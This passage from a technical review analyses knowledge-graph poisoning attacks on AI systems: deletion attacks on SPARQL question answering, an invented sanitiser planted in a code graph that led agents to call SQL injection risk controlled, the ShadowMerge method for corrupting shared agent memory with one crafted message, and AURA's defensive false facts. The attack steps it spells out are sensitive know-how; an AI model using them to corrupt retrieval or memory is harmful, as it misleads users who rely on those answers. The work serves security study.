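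Deletion is more limited. When a query only matches a pattern, deleting triples can remove answers but can't add any. Deletion can produce a new wrong answer only if the query also performs another operation, such as counting, sorting or excluding.

Adding a false fact can also remove a correct answer when a query excludes entries based on that fact. For example, a query for a city's current mayor may leave out anyone whose term has an end date, so adding a false end date to the real mayor's term removes the mayor from the results.

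On Wikidata, adding a false statement can replace the right answer even in a simple lookup, because each statement has a rank. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Allow searching in GraphQL by best rank*, editors give "preferred" rank to the most current or best-supported statement and "deprecated" to known errors, while "normal" is the default. Malyshev, Krötzsch and colleagues explain in *Getting the Most out of Wikidata* (2018) that the site creates simple triples only for the highest-ranked statements about an entity and property. Suppose a politician's true birthplace has normal rank and someone adds a false one with preferred rank. A query that uses the simple triples then returns only the false birthplace, although the true one is still on the page.

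Such an edit takes effect quickly. In 2018, the public query service usually picked up changes in less than 60 seconds and answered over 100 million queries a month.

### Deleting triples behind a question-answering program

Pokharel and colleagues describe their attack, LoSA, as the first on systems that answer questions by translating them into SPARQL. They attacked MST5, a multilingual system of this kind that works with DBpedia or Wikidata. The attack has three steps for each question.

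1. Translate the question into SPARQL and run the query to find the right answer.
2. Collect the triples that contain this answer and use one of the query's relations, taking a random sample if there are too many.
3. Delete some of these triples, up to the edit budget, and run the query again.

One of the paper's example queries is for the daughter of the person who discovered radium. The query goes from radium to Marie Curie and then to Irène Joliot-Curie, so the attacker would delete the triple that links mother and daughter.

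Pokharel and colleagues started with 486 questions. They discarded 216 because the query or answer was missing or invalid, and another 62 because the answer was a date, a number or something else that wasn't an entity. That left 208, none of which asked for a count.

Seven deletions per question, the most effective budget, replaced the answer with a different one for 33.3% of questions on DBpedia and 11.4% on Wikidata. If empty answers also count as successes, the rates are about 70% and 60%. (Neither 33.3% nor 11.4% of 208 questions is a whole number, so some runs may have covered fewer.) The deletions had little effect on other questions, for which F1 stayed at about 0.98.

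The lower rates are the better measure of false answers, because a system that returns nothing at least shows that something is missing. But even they may be too high for MST5, because the published procedure reruns the same query after the deletions and counts any different answer as a success. If a query only matches a pattern, deletions can remove answers but can't add any. For example, Marie Curie had two daughters, Irène and Ève. If the graph includes both, deleting the link to Irène changes the answer to Ève alone, which is incomplete but true.

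Superlative questions are different because deleting the top item makes the runner-up the answer. Pokharel and colleagues found that the attack succeeded mostly on complex questions, including superlatives, conjunctions (such as films with a particular director and actor), and indirect relationships (such as family ties). They don't report a success rate for each type, so it's unclear how many successful attacks produced false answers and how many shortened lists.

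The form of the query is a simpler explanation for this pattern than theirs, which is that the system is weak at reasoning and stores facts in isolation. After the attack, the database still sorts and combines facts correctly, but some of the facts are missing.

Pokharel and colleagues suggest that the attack worked better on DBpedia because DBpedia is sparser and its relations are less consistent, while Wikidata has more redundant connections and a standard identifier for each property. They also suggest that Wikidata's many alternative names and more complex queries help preserve answers.

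The results only partly support this. If the figures with and without empty answers come from the same runs, about 37% of answers became empty on DBpedia and about 49% on Wikidata. Greater redundancy should have left Wikidata with fewer empty answers than DBpedia. DBpedia's questions may instead have had longer lists of answers, so that losing one still left others. The copies also dated from different years, 2016 for DBpedia and 2020 for Wikidata.

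Measuring redundancy directly would help settle this. *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (2024) defines the resilience of a yes-or-no query as the smallest number of facts someone must remove to change its answer from yes to no. "Does any bridge cross the Wen?" has a resilience of 2, because the graph has two such bridges. Comparing the resilience of the same questions on DBpedia and Wikidata would show whether Wikidata's answers have more support.

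LoSA tests only deletion. An attacker who can insert triples has more control, because they can choose which wrong answer to add. The bridge example suggests that one insertion could replace the answer to a superlative question, but LoSA's results don't show how often this would work on MST5.

### An invented safety check in a graph of software

*Oracle Poisoning* tests inserting false facts into a graph that an AI agent queries. The graph is a company's working map of its software code, with about 42 million nodes. Nodes represent functions, packages and other parts of the code, and links show function calls and package dependencies. Agents access the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools, and query it in Cypher.

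The main example concerns SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. Programs can prevent this with a sanitiser, a function that makes the input safe before it reaches the database. The researchers added three functions to the graph and linked them in order: one receives a user's request, the next sanitises the input and the last runs the database query. The sanitiser did not exist in the real code.

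Before the edit, the agent searched for the function that receives requests, found nothing and replied that it could not confirm any sanitising. After the edit, it followed the invented chain and concluded that the risk of SQL injection appeared to be under control. In a follow-up, the agent searched the records of planned and completed work and found no mention of the sanitiser. It kept its conclusion, explaining that such records don't cover every code change.

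Nothing in the original graph contradicted the invented chain, so this test was easier for the attacker than the film question, where the true location stays in the graph beside the false one. The model also had no relevant knowledge from training to check the claim against, as with the fictional drugs in the previous section.

The researchers then ran 30 trials with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each trial, the model had a tool for querying the graph. The researchers asked the model whether the code protected against SQL injection and told it to answer yes or no with a brief reason. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the invented sanitiser.

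That count includes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the raters first classed as mixed. The researchers reclassified them because the model had accepted the claim and added only minor caveats. Without that change, Claude's rate is 80%, and the other eight models stay at 100%.

In these trials, the tool returned the same three false functions whatever the model queried, without searching the 42-million-node graph. When the researchers repeated the trials with a live database that ran the model's queries, the results were the same, including the 80% for Claude. The models could therefore find the false functions with their own queries, at least in that database.

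Other kinds of false entry had mixed success:

- A fake release of a software package, numbered 99.0.1, misled all nine models in all 270 trials. Asking for the latest version is a superlative question, so the highest number won.
- Altering the record of a real function, so that it appeared to be safe and reviewed by the security team, worked in every trial on three models.
- Planting insecure code as the company's usual way of doing things worked in only 0% to 20% of trials. The models recognised the code as bad practice.

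In the last case, the models had general knowledge that contradicted the false entry, but they had none about a private package's version history.

### How careful does the attacker have to be?

The researchers varied how convincing the invented sanitiser looked and tested three models. The table shows how often each model accepted the sanitiser when the tool returned it.

| The false entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
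|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious name, such as "hack_sanitize_v2" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasonable name, but with a warning sign such as the wrong file extension | 31.6% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Name in the usual style, with a reference to the security organisation OWASP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with invented reviews and security tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models did notice crude forgeries, so they were not simply accepting anything the tool returned. But the signs they noticed were on the surface, and an attacker who can read the graph can copy its naming style. (The paper describes these figures as strict counts, which conflicts with the strict 80% it gives elsewhere for Claude in the third row.)

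How the data reached the model also mattered. In some tests, the researchers pasted the invented chain into the prompt as text. They had also started some false names with the label "SecurityTest_V2_" so that they could find and remove the entries later, and they checked whether this label affected the results.

| Model | Pasted, with label | Pasted, without label | From the tool, without label |
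|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% and 40% (two runs) | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% and 13% (two runs) | 0% | 100% |

Four of these models always or usually rejected the unlabelled data when it was pasted into the prompt, but always accepted it when it came from the tool. A test that only pastes false triples could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

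It's less clear that the tool itself caused the difference, because the pasted and tool versions also differed in their instructions and format. A separate experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested all 16 combinations of four features (the type of message, the data format, a description of the data's structure and the model's general instructions) ten times each. Claude accepted the data every time when it came in a user's message or from a tool in JSON, a structured data format. When the tool returned plain text, acceptance ranged from 40% to 100%. Delivery by tool therefore did not increase Claude's acceptance of the data, and it reduced acceptance when the data was in plain text.

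The paper calls the label a minor cue for scepticism, but the models accepted the pasted data more often with the label than without it. The effect was also large for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only with pasted data, had an acceptance rate of 100% with the label and 0% without it. The main trials with nine models didn't use the label, so it can't explain the 100% acceptance rate in those trials.

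### What the 100% figure leaves out

The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the function's security instead of a yes or no, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper attributes the drop to hedging, so the low rates don't mean that the models detected the false entry. A hedged answer could still leave a reader believing the sanitiser exists.

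The paper argues that yes-or-no questions are the most common kind for agents, but it offers no usage data. Such questions are a natural choice for an automated check that must approve or block a piece of code. A developer who asks an agent to review a function's security is asking something closer to an open-ended question.

The 100% figure also applies only when the false entry is already in the graph. In the system the researchers tested, agents connected to the database through a shared account that could write as well as read, so any logged-in user could have added one. An outsider would have to trick such a user into running a query, or tamper with the process that loads data into the graph. The researchers didn't measure how likely either method is to succeed, and a company can block the most direct attack by giving its agents read-only access. Based on public documentation, the researchers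 think four other code-analysis products may be open to similar attacks, but they didn't test this by attacking them.

There is also no comparison with people. A human reviewer who saw a well-named sanitiser in the company's own records might believe it too. If so, the problem lies more in the graph's security than in the models. As of late 2026, all nine models are also at least a generation old.

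### Planting a conflict through conversation

An attacker who can't write to a graph may be able to get an agent to do it. Some agents keep long-term memory as a graph and add to it after each conversation. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, in which a language model turns entities and relations from the conversation into triples such as (Alice, lives in, San Francisco). If the graph already has an entity with a similar meaning, the system attaches the new triple to it. To answer a later question, the system retrieves triples connected to the entities in the question.

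When several users share a memory, one person's message can affect another person's answer. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this. The attacker has an ordinary user account and sends one ordinary message. They can't see the graph, but they know which question they want to corrupt and can guess its correct answer from public information. This route is less direct than the edits in the rest of this section, but it targets a graph already in use.

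One test question asks whether an increase in nitric oxide is crucial to the effects of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, over time. The right answer is yes, and the attacker wants no. Simply telling the agent "no" often fails, because the system may not turn the statement into a triple, may attach it to the wrong entity, or may not retrieve it for the question. The false triple needs to take the same place in the graph as the true one:

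true triple: (a, r, v)
false triple: (a, r′, v′)

Here a is an entity the question will mention, such as nitric oxide, and v′ contradicts v. The memory treats r and r′ as the same kind of relation, so a search that finds the true triple is likely to find the false one too.

The attacker prepares the message in three stages, using public models and sample questions as a surrogate for the hidden memory.

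1. Choose the entity in the question that similar questions are most likely to retrieve.
2. Choose a relation that the memory will probably merge with the true one, and a value that supports the wrong answer.
3. Word the triple as a natural message, testing different versions for how easily the surrogate retrieves them and how ordinary they sound.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on Mem0 with medical questions from PubMedQA, shopping tasks from WebShop, and simulated office and household tasks from ToolEmu. They ran 113 experiments, each with its own memory and five target questions. GPT-5.5 built the graph and answered the questions. The table shows how often the agent gave the answer or took the action the attacker wanted.

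| Attack | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, an earlier attack on agent memory | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0% | 29.3% |
| GRAGPoison | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GRAGPoison (Liang and colleagues' attack from the second section) and MINJA, because neither was designed for a shared graph memory and the researchers had to adapt both to work through ordinary messages. The low score for the plain false statement is more informative, because it shows how much of ShadowMerge's success comes from fitting the triple to the graph.

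Most of the difficulty lies in getting the false triple retrieved. On average, ShadowMerge's triple attached to the right entity in 95.8% of cases, the system retrieved it in 94.8%, and the attacker got the intended result in 93.8%. When retrieved, the triple was the top result in 91.6% of cases and almost always determined the answer. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 98.4% without the attack to 97.3% with it.

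Several features of the experiment helped the attacker. Each memory contained one true message about the target entity and one false one, and the false one came last. A fact that many users had confirmed might be harder to override. The agent was also instructed to use relevant evidence from memory, which may have discouraged it from relying on its training. Increasing the number of unrelated messages from 20 to 40 made little difference, and the attack succeeded 90% of the time with 40.

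The attack also depends on users sharing a memory. If each user has a separate one, the false triple stays in the attacker's own.

### Why doesn't the memory resolve the conflict?

According to Chhikara and colleagues, Mem0 checks new triples against existing ones, and a language model decides whether to mark an old one as invalid. But Luo and colleagues say current systems leave conflicts between new and old triples unresolved.

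*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested several memory systems on facts that change over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Graphiti, a graph memory, marked outdated facts as invalid when new ones arrived, but its default search did not use those marks.

Keeping both outdated and current versions of a fact can greatly lower a language model's score, even without an attacker. Murshed compared two memories that returned the same top statement for each of 468 test questions. One also kept the outdated versions, which could appear lower in the results. Without dates to show which version was current, two language models scored 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points lower with that memory. A false triple can presumably cause similar errors even when the true one ranks first.

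Resolving the conflict automatically is also risky because the system may keep the wrong triple. *MoM* (2026) gave Graphiti two reports that placed the same object in different locations, with no indication of which was more reliable. Both reports remained valid in only 10.7% of the graphs. Before any further evidence arrived, Graphiti's answers matched the location that later proved correct 50% of the time, no better than chance.

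If a memory always returns the newest statement, an attacker can remove the true triple from the results by adding a false one after it. ShadowMerge succeeded 80% of the time in a small test on Graphiti, compared with 92% on Mem0 for the same tasks. The drop came from false triples that failed to attach to the right entity, so the test is no evidence that Graphiti's handling of conflicts protected it.

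## What makes a false triple look plausible?

A false triple that fits a graph well enough to be retrieved may still look wrong to a person, and one that would fool a person may look odd to a program. Depending on the system, it may face up to four checks:

- type rules, which state what kinds of entity a relation can link, such as a film and a person for "directed by"
- a statistical anomaly detector, which looks for triples unlike the rest of the graph
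- a human editor, who compares the triple with what they know or can look up
- the answering model, which may use the triple or ignore it

These checks rely on different evidence, so the same triple can pass one and fail another.

### One triple at a time

CRIAGE's triple (Gmina Krzeszyce, has gender, Amsterdam) fails any sensible type rule, and no editor would accept it, but it can still affect an embedding model because the model trains on whatever triples it receives.

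An editor would immediately reject the symmetry attack's triple (England, located in, Manchester), but it passes the type rules if they class both entities simply as places. ROAR's category rule might distinguish countries from cities, in which case the triple would fail.

Type rules offer even less protection when the system itself turns an attacker's text into triples. Neo4j's *Structure Is Not Security* (2026), a description of a conference talk, argues that schemas and type checks don't keep an AI agent's graph memory safe. The extraction step gives the attacker's claims the proper types, so they may pass the database's checks.

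The triple (Titanic, directed by, Martin Scorsese) comes from AURA, a method described below. It links a film to a director. AURA picks such names from the top of a link prediction model's ranking, so a detector that uses similar scores is unlikely to flag the triple. Anyone who knows the film would notice the error, and a language model might too if it learned in training that James Cameron directed Titanic.

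AURA also produced (Sinking of the Lusitania, directed by, James Cameron). For this triple, a language model had to name something in the same category as "Titanic". The prompt gave only the name, and the model apparently took it to mean the ship. A type rule would reject the triple if the graph listed the sinking as an event, but whoever creates a new entity can label it a film.

The fake software release in *Oracle Poisoning* had a correctly formatted version number, 99.0.1, and misled all nine models. A developer who knew the package had only reached version 4 would probably be suspicious, and a program that checks for large jumps in version numbers could flag it.

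The false triple in the film example, (Manchester, located in, England), may be the hardest of these to catch. Its types are right, and it is true of another place with the same name. An editor has to notice that the entry is for the American town, and a language model given only the names may not identify which Manchester is meant. A detector might still flag the triple if the town's other links all lead to Massachusetts.

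### Does a plausible triple do less damage?

Against an embedding model, a more plausible false triple can do less damage. In the earlier CRIAGE example with H = 2, raising φ, the false triple's initial probability, from 0.1 to 0.9 would reduce the drop in the target's score from about 0.43 to about 0.05. *Mind The Margins* found that the least likely false triples usually did the most damage.

Those results measure how far correct answers fall. An attacker who wants the model to predict a particular false fact has to supply evidence for it, and absurd evidence may not help.

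You, Sheng and colleagues (2023) designed an attack called MaSS that supplies such evidence. The attacker adds a short chain of meaningful triples, called an indicative path, that supports the false conclusion, rather than a single odd triple. Suppose Anna Berg, the invented bridge designer, is Swedish, and the attacker wants a model to predict that she is Norwegian. The graph already contains (Bergen, located in, Norway), so the attacker adds (Anna Berg, born in, Bergen). If most people in the graph have the nationality of the country where they were born, the model will tend to predict the false nationality, even though the graph contains no triple for it.

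The attacker's program searches for paths that make the false prediction as likely as possible while satisfying rules about meaning and leaving the model's other predictions intact. The composition attack described earlier builds a similar chain, but it uses the target model's vectors to choose relations, whereas MaSS works without access to the model.

According to You and colleagues' theory, an attack's success against an unknown model depends on how plausible the triples on the path are. This is likely because different models trained on the same graph learn many of the same regularities, while an odd triple that exploits one model's vectors may not affect another's. MaSS therefore avoids much of the conflict between plausibility and effect. Each triple on the path can look reasonable, and the attacker never adds the surprising conclusion itself to the graph.

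You et al. tested MaSS on six embedding models and measured how often the models predicted the attacker's false facts. They report that the attack was effective without access to the models and stealthy, in the sense that the models still worked normally on other queries. This sense of "stealthy" doesn't cover whether an editor would notice the added triples, although the rules about meaning should make them less obvious.

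### AURA: false facts planted by the owner

*Making Theft Useless* (January 2026) proposes AURA, a method that uses false facts to spoil stolen copies of a graph. The owner keeps a secret key that filters out the false facts. A watermark, by contrast, can only help trace a leak, and only if the owner sees the thief's output, which a thief who uses the graph privately never reveals.

AURA has four steps.

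1. Choose where to put the false facts. The program finds the smallest set of entities that touches every link, so that no part of the graph is out of reach. In the toy film graph from the first section, Manchester, Massachusetts and England are enough. Above about 150,000 entities, an exact solution takes too long, so the program uses a shortcut that favours well-connected entities whose neighbours have few links. In a part of Freebase with 1.76 million entities, it needed only 19,924.
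2. Generate candidates. For a false link, the program takes a true triple and replaces one end with another entity that a link prediction model ranks highly. For a false entity, a language model suggests a name in the same category as a real one, and the program copies all the real entity's links to it.
3. Keep the candidate that changes answers most. The program answers a set of questions with and without each candidate, turns the answers into vectors and measures the distance between them. For each chosen entity, it keeps the candidate with the largest average distance.
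4. Mark every entity and link, true or false, with an encrypted 0 or 1 in a field with a bland name such as "remark". After retrieval, the owner's system decrypts the marks and discards the false items.

The encryption has to include a random element. If every encrypted 0 looked the same, a thief could sort the graph into two groups without the key.

The researchers tested AURA on four graphs with four language models. A system using the stolen graph correctly answered only about 5% of the questions it had answered correctly from the clean graph. The owner's system gave the same answers as before to every question and took at most 14% longer.

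The 5% figure depends on strict marking. On MetaQA, a set of film questions, 56.6% of the thief's wrong replies contained the right answer together with a false one. When asked for the genre of *Addicted*, for example, the system added comedy to the correct answers, drama and thriller. Another 24.7% of the wrong replies were entirely wrong, and 18.7% were refusals. If every reply that included the right answer counted as correct, the thief's accuracy on MetaQA would be about 59%.

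The language model sometimes used the true fact instead of the false one, even though the prompt limited it to the retrieved facts. The researchers expect this to happen less often with private graphs, but all four test graphs contain public facts.

They also conclude that plausible false facts aren't enough and an owner should select the most disruptive ones. But choosing candidates at random reduced the damage by only 10% to 15%, so most of the effect didn't depend on that selection. The need for plausibility seems to hinder an attacker less here than CRIAGE estimates, because a triple in a retrieval system doesn't have to change any vectors.

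### Could a thief find the false facts?

The researchers tried several ways of detecting or removing the false triples from the MetaQA graph.

| Method | What it looks for | False triples found |
|---|---|---|
| ODDBALL | Entities with unusual patterns of links | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec | Links between entities that don't seem to belong together | 3.3% |
| ODDBALL and Node2Vec together | Either of the above | 5.5% |
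| SEKA | Unusual structure and meaning combined | 5.5% |
| TransE, trained on the clean graph | Triples with low scores | 19.8% |

Even after cleaning with TransE, the thief's accuracy was only 17.7%.

AURA generated false facts with a language model and with link prediction, and each kind was vulnerable to a different check. The structural detector caught 20.7% of the false facts when the language model generated all of them, and the Node2Vec check caught 28.7% when link prediction did. The researchers conclude that combining the two kinds makes the false facts harder to find.

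However, mixing alone can't explain rates as low as those in the table. If each kind of false triple were as easy to catch in the mixture as on its own, a structural detection rate of 4.1% would mean that the language model generated at most about 20% of the false triples. By the same reasoning, link prediction generated at most about 12%. These shares add up to at most about 32%, but the two methods generated all of the false triples, so at least one kind must have been harder to catch in the mixture than on its own.

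One possible reason is the number of false triples. The clean MetaQA graph has 134,741 triples, and the researchers added 252,145, so about 65% of the resulting graph was false. An anomaly detector flags exceptions, but here the false triples were the majority. They may have escaped detection because they changed what counted as normal, whether or not each one was convincing.

The researchers also don't report how many true triples the detectors flagged. Flagging 4.1% of the graph's triples at random would catch about 4.1% of the false ones too, so it's unclear whether the detectors did better than chance.

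The TransE test gave the thief the clean graph, which is unrealistic because a thief who had it would have no reason to steal it. But AURA picks false links that score highly in a link prediction model, so TransE, another such model, is poorly suited to finding them.

A simpler check, such as a rule that each film has one release year, might do better in some cases. The thief's system retrieved three release years for *Addicted* (1997, 1999 and 2014). The rule would expose the conflict, though it wouldn't show which year was right.

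Some of the links meant to be false might be true, because AURA excludes only the original tail when it replaces the tail of a triple, and link prediction is designed to find true facts missing from a graph. This hardly matters to the owner, whose filter removes every addition, but it could make the additions harder for a thief to identify as errors.

### Why an attacker can't do what an owner can

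AURA's results suggest that a false triple chosen to fit a graph's patterns can often pass checks based on those patterns. They are weaker evidence that a hostile edit would go unnoticed, because in AURA the graph's owner adds the false triples. The owner can read the whole graph, create entities, add a quarter of a million triples and test each candidate on a working system, and no other editor will reverse the changes. The owner also accepts any wrong answer, while an attacker often wants a specific one.

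A thief looking for the false facts AURA adds has one copy of the graph and no record of how it changed. An organisation looking for false facts an attacker has added to its graph may have backups, an edit history and the original sources, so it could compare the graph with an earlier version. But an attacker who adds five triples leaves far fewer to find than AURA does.

### What do stealth tests measure?

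*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to measure the stealth of a poisoning attack. Research on knowledge graphs uses several measures, some of which have little to do with whether anyone would notice the edits.

A common test is whether the system still answers other questions correctly. Pokharel and colleagues' deletions did well on this test, which helps hide an attack if the operator watches only overall accuracy. But the test measures side effects, so an absurd triple can also do well on it. For example, CRIAGE's triple about a Polish district's gender would probably leave most other answers unchanged.

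Pokharel and colleagues also measured changes in centrality. With a budget of seven deletions, PageRank changed by about 0.002 and betweenness by 0.0003. Eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to links with influential entities, changed by 0.053. They conclude that such attacks can evade standard integrity checks, but they didn't run those checks or compare their deletions with random ones. DBpedia has about 1.3 billion triples, so almost any seven deletions would leave its overall structure intact.

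The scale of these figures is also unclear. PageRank scores usually add up to 1 across the whole graph, so the average for DBpedia's 6.6 million entities would be about 0.00000015. On that scale, a change of 0.002 would be enormous for an ordinary entity.

These centrality measures also don't depend on what a link means. Changing (Drug A, treats, asthma) to (Drug A, causes, asthma) would leave all three unchanged, although the new triple could be dangerous.

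*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* proposes grading attacks by the simplest statistics that would expose them to someone who knows the clean data. Adding a triple changes the total number of triples, which is the easiest statistic to check. An attacker who can alter triples could avoid this by swapping the tails of (Manchester, located in, Massachusetts) and (Oxford, located in, England). The total and the number of times each entity and relation appears would stay the same. Only the pairings would be wrong, and checking combinations of features takes much more time and memory.

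Detector scores are more relevant to stealth, but a triple that passes two detectors might not pass a third. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), which studies systems that retrieve text, defines stealth as a game in which a defender sees the passages retrieved for a question and must decide whether an attacker has added any. The attack is stealthy only if no practical method does much better than guessing, so a defender gains nothing by calling everything poisoned. The same game would work with retrieved triples. An experiment can disprove a claim of stealth by finding one good detector, but it can't prove the claim because it can't try every possible method.

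None of these measures shows what a person would notice. *Hide and Seek* (2022) argues that claims of stealth need to be tested with people. In its study of attacks on image classifiers, people readily spotted poisoned images that attackers had designed to match their labels, even without the originals to compare them with.

Neither the AURA experiments nor Pokharel and colleagues' study included human reviewers. A fair test for graphs would mix false triples with genuine recent edits and ask experienced editors to find the false ones, given their usual time and sources. It should report results separately for famous and obscure subjects, since an editor who would notice a triple naming Scorsese as the director of *Titanic* might miss a false one about a rare drug.

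## How many edits does an attack need?

Each false triple increases the risk of detection, so an attacker has good reason to use as few as possible. Published experiments range from one edit per target to 100 false triples for a whole class of questions. Most of these numbers are limits that the researchers set in advance. They seldom searched for the smallest number that would work, so the real minimum may be lower.

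The table lists the budgets of several attacks from earlier sections, with one result for each. The results use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | Edits | Size of graph | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, additions chosen by influence | 1 per target | 87,000 triples (WN18RR) | 0.001% | ComplEx's MRR on the targets: 1.00 → 0.86 |
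| Bhardwaj and colleagues, symmetry | Up to 2 per target | 87,000 triples (WN18RR) | 0.002% | ComplEx's MRR on the targets: 0.89 → 0.56 |
| Zhang and colleagues, direct additions | 6 per target | 141,000 triples (WN18) | 0.004% | TransE's Hits@10 on the targets: 70% → 53% |
| Xi and colleagues, ROAR without changes to the question | 100 for all questions with the trigger | 5.6 million triples (medical graph) | 0.002% | Planted treatment's Hits@5: 10% → 86% |
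| Zhao and colleagues, KG-RAG | Up to 20 per question | 4,228 triples (average WebQSP subgraph) | 0.47% | RoG's F1: 70.3% → 38.1% |
| Pokharel and colleagues, LoSA | 7 deletions per question | 1.3 billion triples (DBpedia) | 0.0000005% | A different answer to 33.3% of questions |
| *Oracle Poisoning*, invented sanitiser | 3 new nodes | 42 million nodes | 0.000007% | Models accepted it in all 269 completed trials |

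### Why percentages mislead

LoSA makes about a third as many edits as the KG-RAG attack, but its edit percentage is almost a million times smaller because it is calculated over all of DBpedia, while the KG-RAG attack's is calculated over a small piece of Freebase. LoSA also chooses its deletions from a small piece of the graph, which Pokharel and colleagues cap at a limit such as 200 triples. Seven deletions are 3.5% of 200 triples.

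The same change of denominator makes the KG-RAG attack look tiny. Freebase has over 30 million entities, according to Zhang and colleagues. If each appears in at least one triple, there must be at least 15 million triples, because a triple links at most two entities. Twenty false triples are then at most 0.00013% of Freebase, less than 1/3,500 of their share of a WebQSP subgraph. But the systems in the experiment never searched all of Freebase, so the smaller percentage is no evidence that 20 triples would be enough there.

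A percentage per target also leaves out the total number of edits. At 20 false triples per question, attacking all 1,628 WebQSP test questions could take 32,560 triples, and attacking the 3,531 questions in Complex WebQuestions could take 70,620. The symmetry attack used two triples per target, but it had up to 1,369 targets on WN18RR, for a total of up to 2,738 false triples, or about 3% of the graph. Zhang and colleagues describe their direct budgets as low enough to go unnoticed, yet six additions for each of 100 targets came to 600.

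Researchers also differ in what they count as an edit. *Oracle Poisoning* reports using 19 false nodes across five scenarios, or 0.000045% of the graph's nodes. That percentage leaves out the false links between them, which the agent needed to follow the invented chain.

### What sets the minimum?

For an exact query, the smallest number of insertions an attack needs is usually the number of conditions that the closest wrong answer fails. The size of the graph hardly matters. Cedar Bridge needed one insertion because only its river was wrong, and a bridge that also had the wrong designer would have needed two.

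The minimum number of deletions depends on how many separate facts support the answer. LoSA deletes triples on its list until it reaches its budget, without testing which ones the answer depends on, so seven deletions is only the budget that worked best for a crude method. A more careful attacker might need only one deletion when a single triple supports the answer.

*Oracle Poisoning* puts the minimum at one or two changes per objective, but five of its six scenarios created three to six nodes. Only the sixth, which altered the record of one real function, stayed within one or two changes. The estimate is still reasonable for the fake software release, because the release itself needed only one node. The scenario's other two nodes were a fake successor to the package and a project that depended on both.

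In a KG-RAG system, a false triple competes for a limited number of places in the prompt. Suppose a retriever passes ten triples to the language model. One false triple in the top ten is enough to give the model a wrong answer, but an attacker would need ten false triples that outrank every true one to keep all the true ones out of the prompt. Adding more false triples after the first can help wrong answers outnumber the right one, as in the question about Michelle Bachelet, but not if they lie on a path that the retriever never looks up.

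In an embedding model, a false triple competes with all the true triples about the same entity, so the minimum number of edits depends on how many true triples there are. The best edit can be hard to find. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that an attacker on FB15k-237 has millions of possible additions around each target entity, but at most thousands of possible deletions. An experiment may use several additions because nobody found the one that would have been enough.

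### A small town and a large city

The earlier TransE example shows how the number of true triples affects the budget. Each true triple pulled Manchester towards (0, 0), each false one pulled it towards (0, 2), and England overtook Massachusetts once Manchester passed (0, 0.5). With n true triples and m false ones, Manchester settles at the average:

(0, 2m/(n + m))

This is past (0, 0.5) only if m is more than a third of n.

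Suppose that a small town and a large city both start at (0, 0). The town has four true triples, about the average for an entity in WN18RR, and the city has 38, about the average in FB15k-237. The attacker needs two false triples to move the town far enough, because one moves it only to (0, 0.4) and a second moves it to (0, 0.67). Moving the city far enough takes 13, because 12 move it only to (0, 0.48).

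The numbers are different for other systems:

| System | Town, 4 true triples | City, 38 true triples |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 2 | 13 |
| Exact query for a single fact | 1 | 1 |
| Retriever that follows a two-hop path | 2 if the first link is missing | 1 if the first link exists |

The exact query returns the false answer no matter how many other facts the graph holds about the place. If the retriever follows paths, a well-connected entity may even be easier to attack, because the graph is more likely to already contain the first link in the path. Zhao and colleagues' attacker needs to add only one triple when that link exists, as it did for Bachelet and Chile, and two when the path needs a random bridge.

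Experiments on embedding models broadly fit this account. Bhardwaj and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared the triples they chose to add with random additions. The chosen triples generally did more damage, relative to the random ones, on WN18RR and WN18, where entities have few triples, than on the Freebase graphs.

In Xi and colleagues' tests of ROAR, false triples alone were most successful at planting an answer to treatment questions, even though these use the medical graph, where entities have more triples on average. That graph has 5.6 million triples and 85,000 entities, so an entity appears in about 133 triples on average, compared with about 11 in their cybersecurity graph. The average number of triples may be a poor guide here because the attack moves a particular anchor and its neighbours, and a symptom such as a sore throat may have far fewer triples than a common drug.

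### When more edits stop helping

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of false triples for each planted answer and measured the effect on RoG and GCR. The damage increased until there were about four triples per answer, then levelled off. They point out that RoG was already producing few exact matches by then, so extra triples mostly moved the planted answers higher in its list of answers.

That can't fully explain the result for GCR, which still scored 34.5% exact match on WebQSP with four triples per answer. Another possible reason is that the attacker runs out of existing paths to complete and has to use more random bridges, which a retriever may be less likely to follow.

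An attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer, rather than any of five, might need only four triples, or about 0.1% of an average WebQSP subgraph. But planting fewer answers would give the attack fewer chances to succeed.

For LoSA, the success rate eventually fell as the budget grew:

| Deletions per question | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
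| Wikidata | 9.8% | 5.6% | 11.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% |

With more than seven deletions, most of the affected questions returned no answer. Pokharel and colleagues don't count this as a success, so the fall in the success rate doesn't mean that the system recovered. An attacker who only wanted to stop the system from answering might prefer to make that many deletions.

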